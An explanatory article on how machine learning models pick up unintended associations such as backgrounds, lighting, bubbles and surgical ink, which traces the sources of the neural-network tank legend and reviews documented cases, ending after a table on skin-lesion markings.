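# How Learning Systems Pick Up Unintended Associations From Their Data

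## What it means for a machine to learn the wrong association

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. This works for tasks whose rules nobody knows how to write down, such as telling one animal from another in a photograph. A characteristic fault of the approach is that a program can get the right answers by using a feature of the examples that its designers never had in mind. A classifier trained on photographs of cows may respond to the grass they stand on, and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Researchers have written about this fault under many names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation, dataset bias, the tank legend (from an often-repeated story about a neural network) and the Clever Hans effect, which is named after a horse.

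The intended cue is the feature of the input that the designers want the system to rely on, here the shape of the cow. An incidental cue is a feature that appears alongside the right answer in the training data but that the designers did not intend the system to use, here the grass.

### How a program learns from examples

Suppose the task is to sort photographs into cows and camels. Each example consists of an input, the photograph stored as a grid of numbers, and a label, the answer a person has attached to it. The program that does the sorting is called a model. It is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Given a photograph, the model produces an output, such as a 70% probability that the animal is a cow. A second formula, the loss, measures the mismatch between output and label as a single number, which is small when the model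 gave the correct answer a high probability and large when it did not.

Training consists of changing the weights, a little at a time, so as to bring down the loss averaged over all the examples in the training set. For n examples with inputs x and labels y, the quantity to bring down is

average loss = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where f stands for the model with its current weights. In machine learning course notes from Duke University the procedure goes by its standard name, empirical risk minimisation. The formula contains no term for what makes something a cow. Anything in the pictures that helps the outputs match the labels will bring the average down, incidental cues included. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes this point and adds that neither greater scale nor naive fine-tuning (a further round of training) easily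 resolves it.

A low average loss on the training set proves little by itself, since a model with enough weights can store the answers. Developers therefore shuffle the data before training, set part of it aside as a test set, and measure the finished model only on that part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends. It works only if the test examples play no part in training, including the choice of settings. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a tutorial from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, compares that independence to a warranty.

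Shuffling assigns photographs to the training and test sets at random, so as a side effect both sets share the regularities of the full collection. If 95% of the cows in the collection stand on grass, so do about 95% of the cows in the test set. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training set.

### Rules that pass the test for the wrong reason

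In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sorted the rules a model might learn by whether they work only on the training data, also on an i.i.d. test set, or even on data that differ systematically from both. They illustrated this with a three-layer toy network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right.

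Some rules fail even on the training pictures. A model that answers "star" whenever it finds a white pixel will be wrong about every moon, because moons have white pixels too. Other rules work only on the training pictures. A model that had memorised each picture down to its stray specks would score perfectly on those pictures and guess on the rest. This is overfitting, and the held-back test set exists to detect it. A shortcut passes this test. It is a learned rule that uses an incidental cue, so it does well on test data like the training data but fails on different data. The intended rule, which in the toy example is to judge by shape, works on all of this data.

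The toy network learned a shortcut. It did very well on new pictures with the usual arrangement but guessed at random once the experimenters controlled for location. Even this shortcut had to combine vertical and horizontal position, since neither alone separates stars from moons. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller than the stars. So at least three rules (shape, size and position) fitted both the training pictures and the i.i.d. test pictures, and no i.i.d. test, however large, could have distinguished them. Testing on pictures with randomised sizes would have exposed a network that counted pixels. As Geirhos and colleagues note, a network cannot infer from such training data which rule its designers intended. Which rule it learns depends partly on how it is built. A convolutional network, for example, could not have learned the position shortcut,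 because it applies the same small filters all over the picture.

Unlike a shortcut, overfitting produces a gap between the score on the training set and the score on the test set. More examples usually reduce overfitting, but more examples from the same source do not remove a shortcut, because the new photographs carry the same association as the old ones. Geirhos and colleagues found no sign that opportunities for shortcuts disappear as datasets grow by orders of magnitude.

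### Cows, camels and the ground they stand on

In an invented collection of 1,000 photographs, half the animals are cows and half are camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The rule under test ignores the animal and answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

| Group | Photographs | Answer of the ground-only rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | cow | 100% |
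| Cows on sand | 25 | camel | 0% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | cow | 0% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | camel | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | | 95% |

The rule is right 950 times in 1,000, and it will do about as well on a test set drawn at random from the same collection. Cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority groups, the training examples in which the incidental cue agrees with the right answer. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, in which the cue disagrees with the right answer. Worst-group accuracy, the share of correct answers in the group where the system does worst, is 0% here.

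The rule's accuracy changes when the photographs come from somewhere else. If ground and animal are unrelated, with 250 pictures in each group, the same rule scores 50%. At a zoo that keeps 95% of its camels on lawns and 95% of its cows on sand, it would score 5%. This kind of difference between a system's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a model that relies too heavily on such cues can be accurate on average yet no better than guessing where the correlation is missing or reversed.

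Average accuracy can also rank two models in the wrong order. A second rule might look only at the animal's shape and get 90% right in each of the four groups. Its overall accuracy would be five points below that of the rule that looks at the ground, so a developer who went by the average would reject it, even though its worst-group accuracy is 90% and the other rule's is 0%.

The ground is still useful information as long as the mix of animals on each ground stays the same. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that the animal's outline favours "camel" by only 4 to 1. If the ground is grass, where cows outnumber camels 19 to 1, and the blur has nothing to do with the ground, the combined odds are 19 to 4 in favour of "cow". Relying on the grass then gives the right answer most often. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a similar result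 for regression, the fitting of a numerical output to many input features: spurious correlations can improve performance on data like the training data. The problem is hard to fix partly because a developer who removes the incidental cue may well see the ordinary test score go down.

Worst-group accuracy can be measured only if someone suspects the incidental cue and records it for every photograph. It is also imprecise for small groups. With 25 cows on sand, a single picture moves the score by four points. Still, the division into groups shows where to look for a wrong association. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for checking text classifiers, focuses on examples where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it. It compares how often the model gives the associated answer there with how often it does so where the cue is absent. In the cow example, the group to check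 is the camels on grass. A rule that uses only the ground answers "cow" for all 25 of them and for none of the 475 camels on sand.

### What "spurious" can mean

The link between grass and cows is a spurious association, a link between an incidental cue and the answer that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation that is not causal but arises by chance or from a confounder, a third factor that influences both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the moon as an example. Its phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two vary together, although lighting up the night would not change the tides. A statistician would call that correlation spurious, but it is dependable, and a model could use night light to predict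 tides reasonably well.

The usual test of causation is to change one thing and see whether another changes, which is impossible with a fixed set of photographs. Bell and Wang argue that this is partly why machine learning researchers judge correlations by other standards. They searched for work on spurious correlations and shortcuts, and from the 713 papers they found, they sampled 200 at random, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 much-cited works. In these 65, they found four practical grounds for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not carry over to unseen data, a human would not use it, or it does harm.

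These standards can disagree about a single cue, such as the presence of words like "gay" or "lesbian" in a system that detects abusive comments. Online abuse falls heavily on minorities, so these words go with abuse in new comments as well as old ones, and Bell and Wang therefore treat the correlation as real and stable. The cue is acceptable if the standard is whether it carries over, but not if the standard is harm, because a model that relies on it will penalise people who mention those groups innocently. The standards also disagree about the correlation between night light and tides, which fails the statistician's test but is acceptable for forecasting tides.

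Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious when it connects the answer to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Its running example is a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds. If the designers want it to classify birds by their own characteristics, the water in the background is an incidental cue, but if they want it to classify by habitat, the water is the intended cue and the bird's appearance is incidental.

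Usage has not settled since. *Probing the Probes* (2025) defines a feature as spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it, while *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* defines it as one that is irrelevant to the function the model is supposed to learn. For a system in use, it seems most helpful to ask whether a correlation carries over to new conditions, because this can be tested. Those conditions must be specified first, since no rule works on every conceivable set of data. Photographs from another city, for example, make a different test from photographs from another continent. Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely name the conditions they have in mind. Harm must be judged separately, because a stable cue may still be one that nobody should want a system to use.

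### The horse and the rats

Comparison with humans can also mislead, because when an animal or a machine gives the answers a person would, onlookers tend to assume it reached them the same way. In Berlin in 1904, a former mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten was exhibiting a horse, Hans, that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof and appeared to read, spell and know the calendar. Hans answered strangers even when von Osten was away. That September, a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none.

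The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran trials in which the questioner did not know the answer. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that the horse read number cards correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present knew it. To test sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums knowing the answers. Large blinders had a similar effect. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

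Hans's cue to stop tapping was a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the number they expected. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movement on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, the horse answered 14. Hans was thus following an incidental cue, the head movement, instead of the intended one, the number on the card. He got new questions at every public exhibition, but the questioner always knew the answers, so thousands of spectators saw him pass.

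Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story of rats that learned a complex maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had appeared to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision at best. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues use such cases to support a rule adapted from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule for studying animals. They argue that researchers should not credit a machine with a high-level ability when shortcut learning can adequately explain what it does.

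There is less evidence for the rats than for the horse. It rests on what Nicholas Rawlins told one member of the group in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019. The essay *Feynman's Maze-Running Story* adds that another member placed the events in Rawlins's laboratory at Oxford. It also traces better-documented work at the University of Michigan, where by the 1930s John F. Shepard and Quin Fischer Curtis were studying rats that seemed to navigate mazes by the sound of the floor.

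## The story of the neural network and the camouflaged tanks

The best-known example of a learned shortcut is even less well sourced than the story about the rats. In the usual version, the US Army wants a program that can spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photograph a wood with tanks in it and then without, and train a neural network, a model built from many simple units that each add up weighted inputs, to tell the two sets apart. The network classifies every photograph correctly, including those the researchers held back from training, but does no better than chance on a new batch. The researchers had taken one set of photographs in sunshine and the other under cloud, and the network had learned to tell sunny scenes from cloudy ones.

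### Two tellings and the lessons drawn from them

The version that most later writers repeat comes from the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, critics of mainstream AI research. In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) call the story a "legend" and set it in the early days of the perceptron, a neural network of the late 1950s. In their version, the tanks stick out clearly from behind the trees. The pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day, and the pictures of empty woods on a cloudy one. The network succeeds on pictures held back for testing but fails on new ones that the researchers later take in the same woods.

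The Dreyfus brothers tell the story to raise a question about what it means to generalise. A network generalises well if it gives the same answer to new inputs of the same type, but someone has to define what counts as the same type. Intelligence tests that ask for the next number in a sequence have the same difficulty. Many continuations fit, and people agree on one only because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. So when a network gives an unexpected answer, the brothers argue, one could equally well conclude that it was using a different definition of the class. On this reading, the tank network generalised well from some sunlit woods to others, and the researchers were wrong about which class they had taught it.

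From this they conclude that a network will generalise in ways people consider proper only if it has the same size, architecture, initial connections and socialisation as the human brain. They add that a network has so many adjustable weights that even tens of thousands of examples do not determine them all. Two networks with different starting weights can therefore agree on every training case and differ completely on new ones.

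That second argument holds up better than the conclusion about brains, at least for the tanks. Photographs of tanks in both kinds of weather would have ruled out the weather definition without any change to the network. A person asked to sort the original photographs into two unnamed piles might well have sorted them by weather too. People think of tanks because they know what the army wants, which is perhaps what the brothers mean by socialisation, but better data can convey some of that.

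Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, told the story in 2008 in more procedural detail. In his version, researchers take 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of plain forest, and train the network on half of each. It also classifies the other half correctly, so it has not merely memorised its examples. The researchers give the network to the Pentagon, which returns it because it does no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the story is true, but takes it to show a basic difficulty in learning from labelled examples, and in AI as a whole. The researchers follow the standard method correctly and still produce a useless system, because the held-back photographs have the same link between weather and tanks as the training ones.

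The two tellings also have the weather the opposite way round. Yudkowsky's tanks sit under cloud and his empty forest in sunshine.

### How the versions differ

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essayist Gwern gathered several dozen tellings and related anecdotes to try to find the original event. He had at first hoped to give Yudkowsky a proper source for the story. A selection shows how much the tellings differ.

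| Telling | What the network had to tell apart | What it used | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | woods with and without tanks | sun for tanks, cloud for none | researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Internet forum post, 1994 | scenes with and without tanks | average brightness | the client supplied new images |
| University lecture, 2002 | friendly and enemy tanks | clean publicity shots against blurred spy photographs | robot tanks fired wildly on hazy days |
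| Essay on computing, 2006 | real tanks and plywood ones | clouds | a third set of pictures |
| Statistics textbook, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun against winter gloom | a demonstration for the military |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | forest with and without camouflaged tanks | cloud for tanks, sun for none | the Pentagon ran its own tests |
| Introductory book on AI, 2012 | scenes with and without tanks | angle of the shadows, morning or afternoon | the network answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

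The date of the story also varies, from the 1960s to the 1980s to the Gulf War of 1991. In some versions, the network fails on photographs from the same collection that were held back from training. That would be overfitting, which is a different fault from learning an unintended association.

The missing source is stronger evidence against the story than disagreement of this kind, since people garble true stories too. Gwern and several others searched for over five years and found only writers who cited other recent writers, most often Hubert Dreyfus, or who called the story possibly apocryphal. Exaggerated versions of true stories can usually be traced to their origin. For example, another piece of AI folklore, that the field's founders promised in 1956 that one student could solve computer vision in a summer, derives from a real and much more modest proposal of 1955. The tank story can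 be traced back only to around 1990. It appears in the 1992 revision of Dreyfus's book against AI but not in the 1972 original, though it would have suited the book's argument.

Jeff Kaufman (2015), in *Detecting Tanks*, noticed that the revised book repeats the passage from the 1992 article almost word for word but drops the words "the legend of", so the book presents the story as fact. Kaufman also found it suspicious that nobody who worked on such a project had come forward to say what really happened, and that the story lets its audience feel superior to experts. One of Kaufman's original arguments assumed that the work could only have taken place in the few years before 1992. Kaufman withdrew it in 2017 when a commenter pointed to a real project from the early 1960s.

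A newer anecdote shows how quickly a story can change in retelling. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, to see whether people would spot the fault. A year later, as Gwern found, a blogger described it as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and failure in AI systems, lists the tank story as Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". *Report 422*, filed under that incident, is a copy of Gwern's collection of versions of the story.

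### What Minsky and Fredkin remembered

Two of the people who told the story had been active in AI in the 1960s and could have had direct knowledge. Marvin Minsky, who wrote a famous critique of perceptrons with Seymour Papert, told two stories in a 2011 video. In one, a friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to tell whether the score of a chorale was by Bach or by a conservatory student. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that, in a bottom corner of the page, one set had single whole notes where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked and agreed that the perceptron had used this difference.

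In the other, a perceptron at an American research institution learned to separate forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from scenes without them, and got every one right. A few hours later, the researchers found that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, which made one set slightly darker, and that the perceptron was measuring the total amount of light. This version doesn't depend on a difference in weather, and the mechanism is quite believable. But while Minsky claims to have found the trick in the music himself, he gives no institution, person or date for the tank story. It is hearsay, though he was better placed than most to have heard correctly.

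Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist whose Los Angeles company did imaging work for military customers, is the only person known to have claimed a part in the story's origin. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier at which a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. He recalled remarking at the end that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without them on a cloudy day, and suggesting that the network might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

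If Fredkin remembered correctly, the pictures on show did contain an association between tanks and brightness, but he did not report that anyone checked whether the network relied on it. Gwern argues that Fredkin, who was well connected in a small field, would have heard of any confirmation and mentioned it. This argument relies on what Fredkin left out of an email written fifty years later, but it seems reasonable. It leaves an audience member's conjecture as the best-documented origin of the story.

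### How a network could measure the light

The conjecture was technically sound. Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, the machine that made the idea famous, looked at the world through a grid of 20 by 20 light sensors that registered shades of grey. Suppose that a single unit receives all 400 values directly, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. The unit computes

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀

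where the x's are the brightness values and the w's are the weights, and answers "tank" if the total exceeds a threshold. If every weight equals 1, the total is simply the amount of light in the photograph.

In the Dreyfuses' version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. If the sunny photographs have an average brightness of 0.6 and the cloudy ones 0.4, the totals across the 400 sensors are around 240 and 160, and a threshold of 200 separates the two sets. A tank that covers 20 sensors can change the total by at most 20, so its presence doesn't affect the answer. The unit scores 100% on both the training photographs and held-back ones from the same two days, as in the story. On a new set in which tanks and empty woods appear equally often in both kinds of weather, it gets only the sunlit tanks and the overcast empty woods right, so it scores 50%, which also matches the story.

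The perceptron's usual training rule could plausibly produce such weights. After a missed tank, it adds the photograph's brightness values to the weights, and after a false alarm it subtracts them. The sunny photographs are brighter by 0.2 at the average sensor, so one miss and one false alarm together raise the weights by about 0.2 on average. Repeated corrections push the weights towards positive values across the whole grid.

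### The Army project that may lie behind the story

Researchers were in fact working on recognising tanks in photographs at the time. In a 1991 foreword quoted by Gwern, Laveen Kanal recalled a project at Philco-Ford in 1962–63, which he and N. C. Randall described in a 1964 conference paper. The first layer of their system had units that each processed a small patch of an aerial photograph, with neighbouring patches overlapping, and two further layers combined the results using weights. Kanal and Randall calculated the weights by statistical methods instead of correcting them example by example. According to Kanal, the method recognised tanks well enough that the Army agency paying for the work, which had been unclassified, decided to classify the final reports. The promised funding then went to a rival group working on optical filtering.

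The only identifiable candidate for the story's origin is a project that its participants remembered as a success. According to Gwern, the 1964 paper uses about as many images as the story describes, but it reports no failure and no later field test that could have exposed one. The aircraft also seem to have flown too low for clouds to appear in the pictures, and the lighting looks similar throughout.

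Kanal and Randall's preprocessing makes the alleged failure even less likely. They reduced the photographs to black and white using an operation called the Laplacian. In its simplest form, this replaces each pixel with four times its own value minus the values of its four neighbours. A pixel of 120 with neighbours of 100, 100, 100 and 110 becomes 480 − 410 = 70. If the whole photograph is darker by 30, the pixel is 90, its neighbours are 70, 70, 70 and 80, and the result is 360 − 290 = 70 again. The operation picks out edges because it keeps only the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a unit that works on its output has no overall brightness to add up. In a 1962 report on the project's preliminary studies, Kanal and four colleagues wrote that one reason for using the Laplacian was that it "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

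This rules out the brightness version of the story, which is Fredkin's and Minsky's. It is less effective against the Dreyfuses' version, in which the network learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them, because the Laplacian would keep the sharp edge of a shadow on sunlit ground. The only evidence against that version is that the lighting in the photographs appears even. Gwern opens by stating that the project could not have run into the problem, but later takes a more careful position that fits the evidence better, calling the 1964 description of the preprocessing "somewhat opaque" and writing only that it is not clear that the system could have latched on to brightness.

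Fredkin may also have heard about a different project. He remembered a "random net" that learned by training, which sounds more like a perceptron than a system with calculated weights. Gwern suspects that Fredkin's remark was about Kanal and Randall's work, that people repeated it until they were reporting the question as a finding, and that the Army's secrecy kept anyone from correcting them. This account is plausible, but only the secrecy is documented.

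Gwern considers it unlikely that another Army programme was the source, because it would have left reports, and tanks do not seem to have been a major concern of early neural network research. Declassified files suggest that the field was more active than this implies. O'Connor (2023), in *Undercover Algorithm*, describes how the CIA's centre for interpreting aerial and satellite photographs investigated the perceptron from 1963 to 1966, as new satellites sent back more film than its staff could examine. A 1966 contract document names other experimental systems, including a "Tactical Target Recognizer" for the Army. The list of figures in a declassified technical report, *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, includes one on "Tanks-Versus-Background Experiments" and others showing an adaptive learning program. These documents are not evidence that a network learned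 the weather, but they mean that another project could be the source of the story even if Kanal and Randall's was not.

The same files show that engineers of the period worried about the condition of their images. According to O'Connor, the CIA's centre judged in 1963 that all such systems shared one limitation, that someone had to standardise a picture's scale and orientation before the machine processed it. An early research report that SRI (2021) has put online describes experiments in removing the grey tones from aerial photographs to leave solid outlines. Researchers who took such steps for other reasons would also have removed much of the brightness cue.

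### Whether to go on telling it

Gwern also argues that a present-day network would be unlikely to fail in exactly this way. Developers commonly standardise the pixel values of their images and train on artificially brightened and darkened copies, which makes brightness useless as a cue. Convolutional networks tend to rely on edges and shapes. Most projects with a few hundred photographs start from a network already trained on a million varied ones. Developers can also check which parts of a picture affect the answer. In 2017 Ryan Henderson and Rasmus Rothe covered parts of a tank photograph and found that hiding the tank's treads disrupted a standard network's classification, while hiding the sky did not.

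This argument is mostly convincing for brightness, but standardising helps only if developers do it for each photograph separately. Subtracting one average from the whole collection doesn't change the difference in brightness between the bright photographs and the dark ones. Most of these measures also don't protect against other incidental cues, such as snow, sand and shadows, because their edges and textures remain when the brightness changes.

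Gwern also argues that the story exaggerates how serious biased data are in practice. If the problem were common, Gwern reasons, people could cite many real systems that failed because of it and would not need a fable. Gwern cites a 2011 comparison of image collections by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, in which the performance of a car classifier trained on one collection fell from 57% to 36% when it was tested on another. Performance did not fall to nearly zero for any pair of collections. Later studies that Gwern cites found smaller losses.

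A biased system is not necessarily worthless, but the car classifier lost more than a third of its accuracy. That figure is an average, which can hide a group of images on which a system fails completely. The tank story is misleading here because its network ends up doing no better than chance, which anyone would notice. A system that uses both the intended cue and an incidental one can be much harder to catch.

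Gwern argues that people should stop telling the story, even as a useful fiction. It doesn't show how often the fault occurs, and developers of diagnostic tools need real cases to test them on. It also suggests that neural networks are toys whose failures are comic and easy to diagnose. Gwern worries more about systems that pursue a badly chosen goal very competently, a problem that better data would not fix.

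There is a strong case against telling the tank story as fact, mainly because documented examples can replace it. Gwern lists several. During the Second World War, the Soviet army trained dogs to attack German tanks but practised on Soviet ones, and the dogs sought out Soviet tanks, apparently because of their fuel. In a 2017 competition to identify fish from photographs, entrants could predict the species from the boat, and a model that had seemed to solve the task almost at once failed on the organisers' validation set. A diagnostic network identified the hospital an X-ray came from by its markings, and Thomas Dietterich's insect classifier relied on bubbles in the preserving alcohol. Gwern notes that standard tests on held-back data caught most of the cases on the list, so not all of them are equivalent to the tank story. Dietterich's case is about as close to it as a real one could be,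 though Dietterich already knew the legend.

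## How weather, background and other incidental cues get into training data

In the tank story, the tanks and the weather were correlated because of the photographers' schedule, not because either affected the other. Incidental cues also get into training data in other ways, and how a cue gets in determines when the association will fail.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes associations that exist in the world from those that arise during data collection. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds, so a random sample of the world's birds would show that link. But if a photographer had signed only the pictures of waterbirds, the signature would predict waterbirds only in that collection. Some cases involve both, as when light varies naturally but becomes associated with a label because each class was scheduled to be photographed at a different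 time of day.

### Light, season and background

A wildlife photograph records a place as well as an animal. The place determines the background and much of the lighting, and it also determines which species are likely to walk past. With arrows running from causes to effects, the pattern is

species in the picture ← place → background and lighting

The place is a confounder here, and the same pattern ties wolves to snow.

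Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, illustrated the problem with three photographs of cows. A commercial image-labelling service labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow".

Three photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues based their main experiment on camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when something warm or moving passes. The background at each site hardly changes, and no photographer chooses when to take the picture. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal such as coyotes and bobcats. They trained a convolutional network on 13,553 pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures from the same ten sites on other days and on pictures from nine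 new sites.

| Input to the network | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error more than doubles at new sites in both rows. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so differences in how common each animal was probably don't explain the increase. Collecting more pictures at the familiar sites would not have helped much. With cropped pictures, the network got 80.6% right at new sites after training on a quarter of the images from each familiar site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all. Beery and colleagues estimated that reaching a given error rate takes about 500 training pictures of a species when the network is tested at familiar sites and about 10,000 when it is tested at new ones.

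How much of this is due to the background is less clear. Cropping out most of the background cut the gap between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11. But cropping also makes the animal larger in the network's input, which should help everywhere, and the remaining gap is large relative to the error at familiar sites. The sites also differed in camera angle and lighting, with some cameras using infrared and others a white flash. Part of the gap may not involve a shortcut, since a network that used only the animal's shape would also do worse on poses that were rare in its training data. In one of the published failures, the network mislabelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a change of place causes errors, but weaker evidence that the network relied on the background.

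Season is another such cue. The vegetation and animals in Beery and colleagues' data changed over the year, so splitting the data at a single date made the task harder. The researchers instead assigned alternate days to training and testing.

These results are from 2018, but researchers still use the pictures. *WildIng* (2026) combines them with photographs from the Serengeti to test whether a model can recognise animals in a different region. Larger models that take both pictures and text are also sensitive to surroundings. *SpurLens* (2025) lists background objects that made five such models more likely to report something that was not in the picture. In three of them, a dock raised the rate of false reports of boats by 19 to 29 percentage points.

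In a recent study of solar panels, the cue was daylight. When something shades part of a panel, the shaded cells can overheat and start a fire, so owners would like software that detects shading from the electrical readings. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (Ombiro and Shibwabo, 2026) compared seven kinds of classifier on data from a rooftop plant on Réunion, where experimenters had shaded the panels on purpose in 17 episodes. The best classifier was right 84% of the time, while always answering "no fault" would have been right 67% of the time. The classifier's average Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.53, on a measure where a constant answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

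Ombiro and Shibwabo then checked how well the time of day alone predicted a fault, and it reached 0.44. The fault-free readings covered a wider range of hours than the faults, so any reading from outside the experimenters' working hours had to be fault-free. The classifiers did not receive the time as an input, but they did receive the energy produced so far that day, which rises from morning to evening and could have indicated the approximate time. The classifiers' scores therefore mix the effects of shade and time of day, as Ombiro and Shibwabo acknowledge. They recommend drawing the fault-free readings from matching conditions. Season may also have contributed, because all 17 fault episodes fell within a span of about 100 days in a 559-day record.

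### Recording one class at a time

The sun would not have become a misleading cue in the solar study if the experimenters had shaded the panels at all hours. The schedule for collecting data can make almost anything correlate with the answer, including things that nobody thinks of as part of the data.

Thomas Dietterich's insect photographs are the clearest example. In a comment that Gwern quotes, Dietterich explains that the project covered 54 classes of insect. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, and the vials were in boxes sorted by class. The student workers who took the photographs naturally did one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they looked different on different days. The resulting chain was

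class of insect → box → day of photography → bubbles

The classifier did surprisingly well. Then a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of a picture that most influence the output, showed that it was using the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich gives no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how much of the performance depended on the bubbles. But this is a first-hand account from the person in charge, and no one has found a comparable account for the tanks.

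Dietterich drew the lesson "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had drawn vials at random from all the boxes, each day's photographs would have shown a mixture of classes, and the bubbles, though still in the pictures, would not have predicted the class. Randomizing would also have dealt with an ageing lamp, a slipping focus or one student's way of placing the vial, without anyone having to think of them. It has to happen before the photography, because shuffling the finished pictures into training and test sets leaves the same bubbles in both.

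Modern datasets can have the same fault. Some systems for diagnosing crop disease combine a photograph of the plant with sensor readings of its surroundings, such as temperature, humidity and soil chemistry. Each reading covers a whole greenhouse or farm, and the dataset attaches it to every photograph taken there until the next reading. The reading therefore identifies the place and day, and if the people taking the photographs found mainly one disease there that day, it also predicts the diagnosis. The fault is harder to recognise here because growing conditions do affect disease, so the readings look like intended cues.

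In *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, Kang (2026) examined a dataset of 5,767 greenhouse photographs that contains only 780 different series of sensor readings. An earlier study had reported that adding the readings to the photographs raised a classifier's score from 0.878 to 0.904, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kang found that 91.9% of that study's test photographs had readings identical to those of a training photograph. A classifier given only the date and time matched the 0.904 score.

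Kang also trained a classifier on the readings alone. It scored 0.885 when photographs with the same readings could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.653 when Kang kept them together on one side. Under both splits, Kang detected no difference between this classifier and one that used only the date and time. In a second dataset, from 24 Korean farms, the date and time predicted the disease about as well as soil chemistry, or better, in all seven crops Kang compared. These datasets therefore cannot show whether a model has learned anything about humidity or soil, though both may still affect plant disease.

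### Rulers and ink in photographs of skin

Some cues get into training data because someone already suspected the answer. Dermatologists tend to measure the moles that worry them, and they sometimes outline them in surgical ink. These moles are more often cancerous, so a ruler or a line of ink in the photograph predicts cancer.

According to press reports quoted by Gwern, a skin cancer classifier that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017 was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. The paper does not mention the problem, and Gwern could not find out how the team detected or fixed it.

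The evidence on ink is much better. Winkler and colleagues (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, 2019) tested a network that was approved for medical use in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. They photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink from a surgical marker, then made a third set by cropping the images to the lesion itself, which removed the ink. The lesions included 23 melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, and 107 harmless moles. Their percentages correspond to these counts.

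| Version of the picture | Melanomas detected, of 23 | False positives, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

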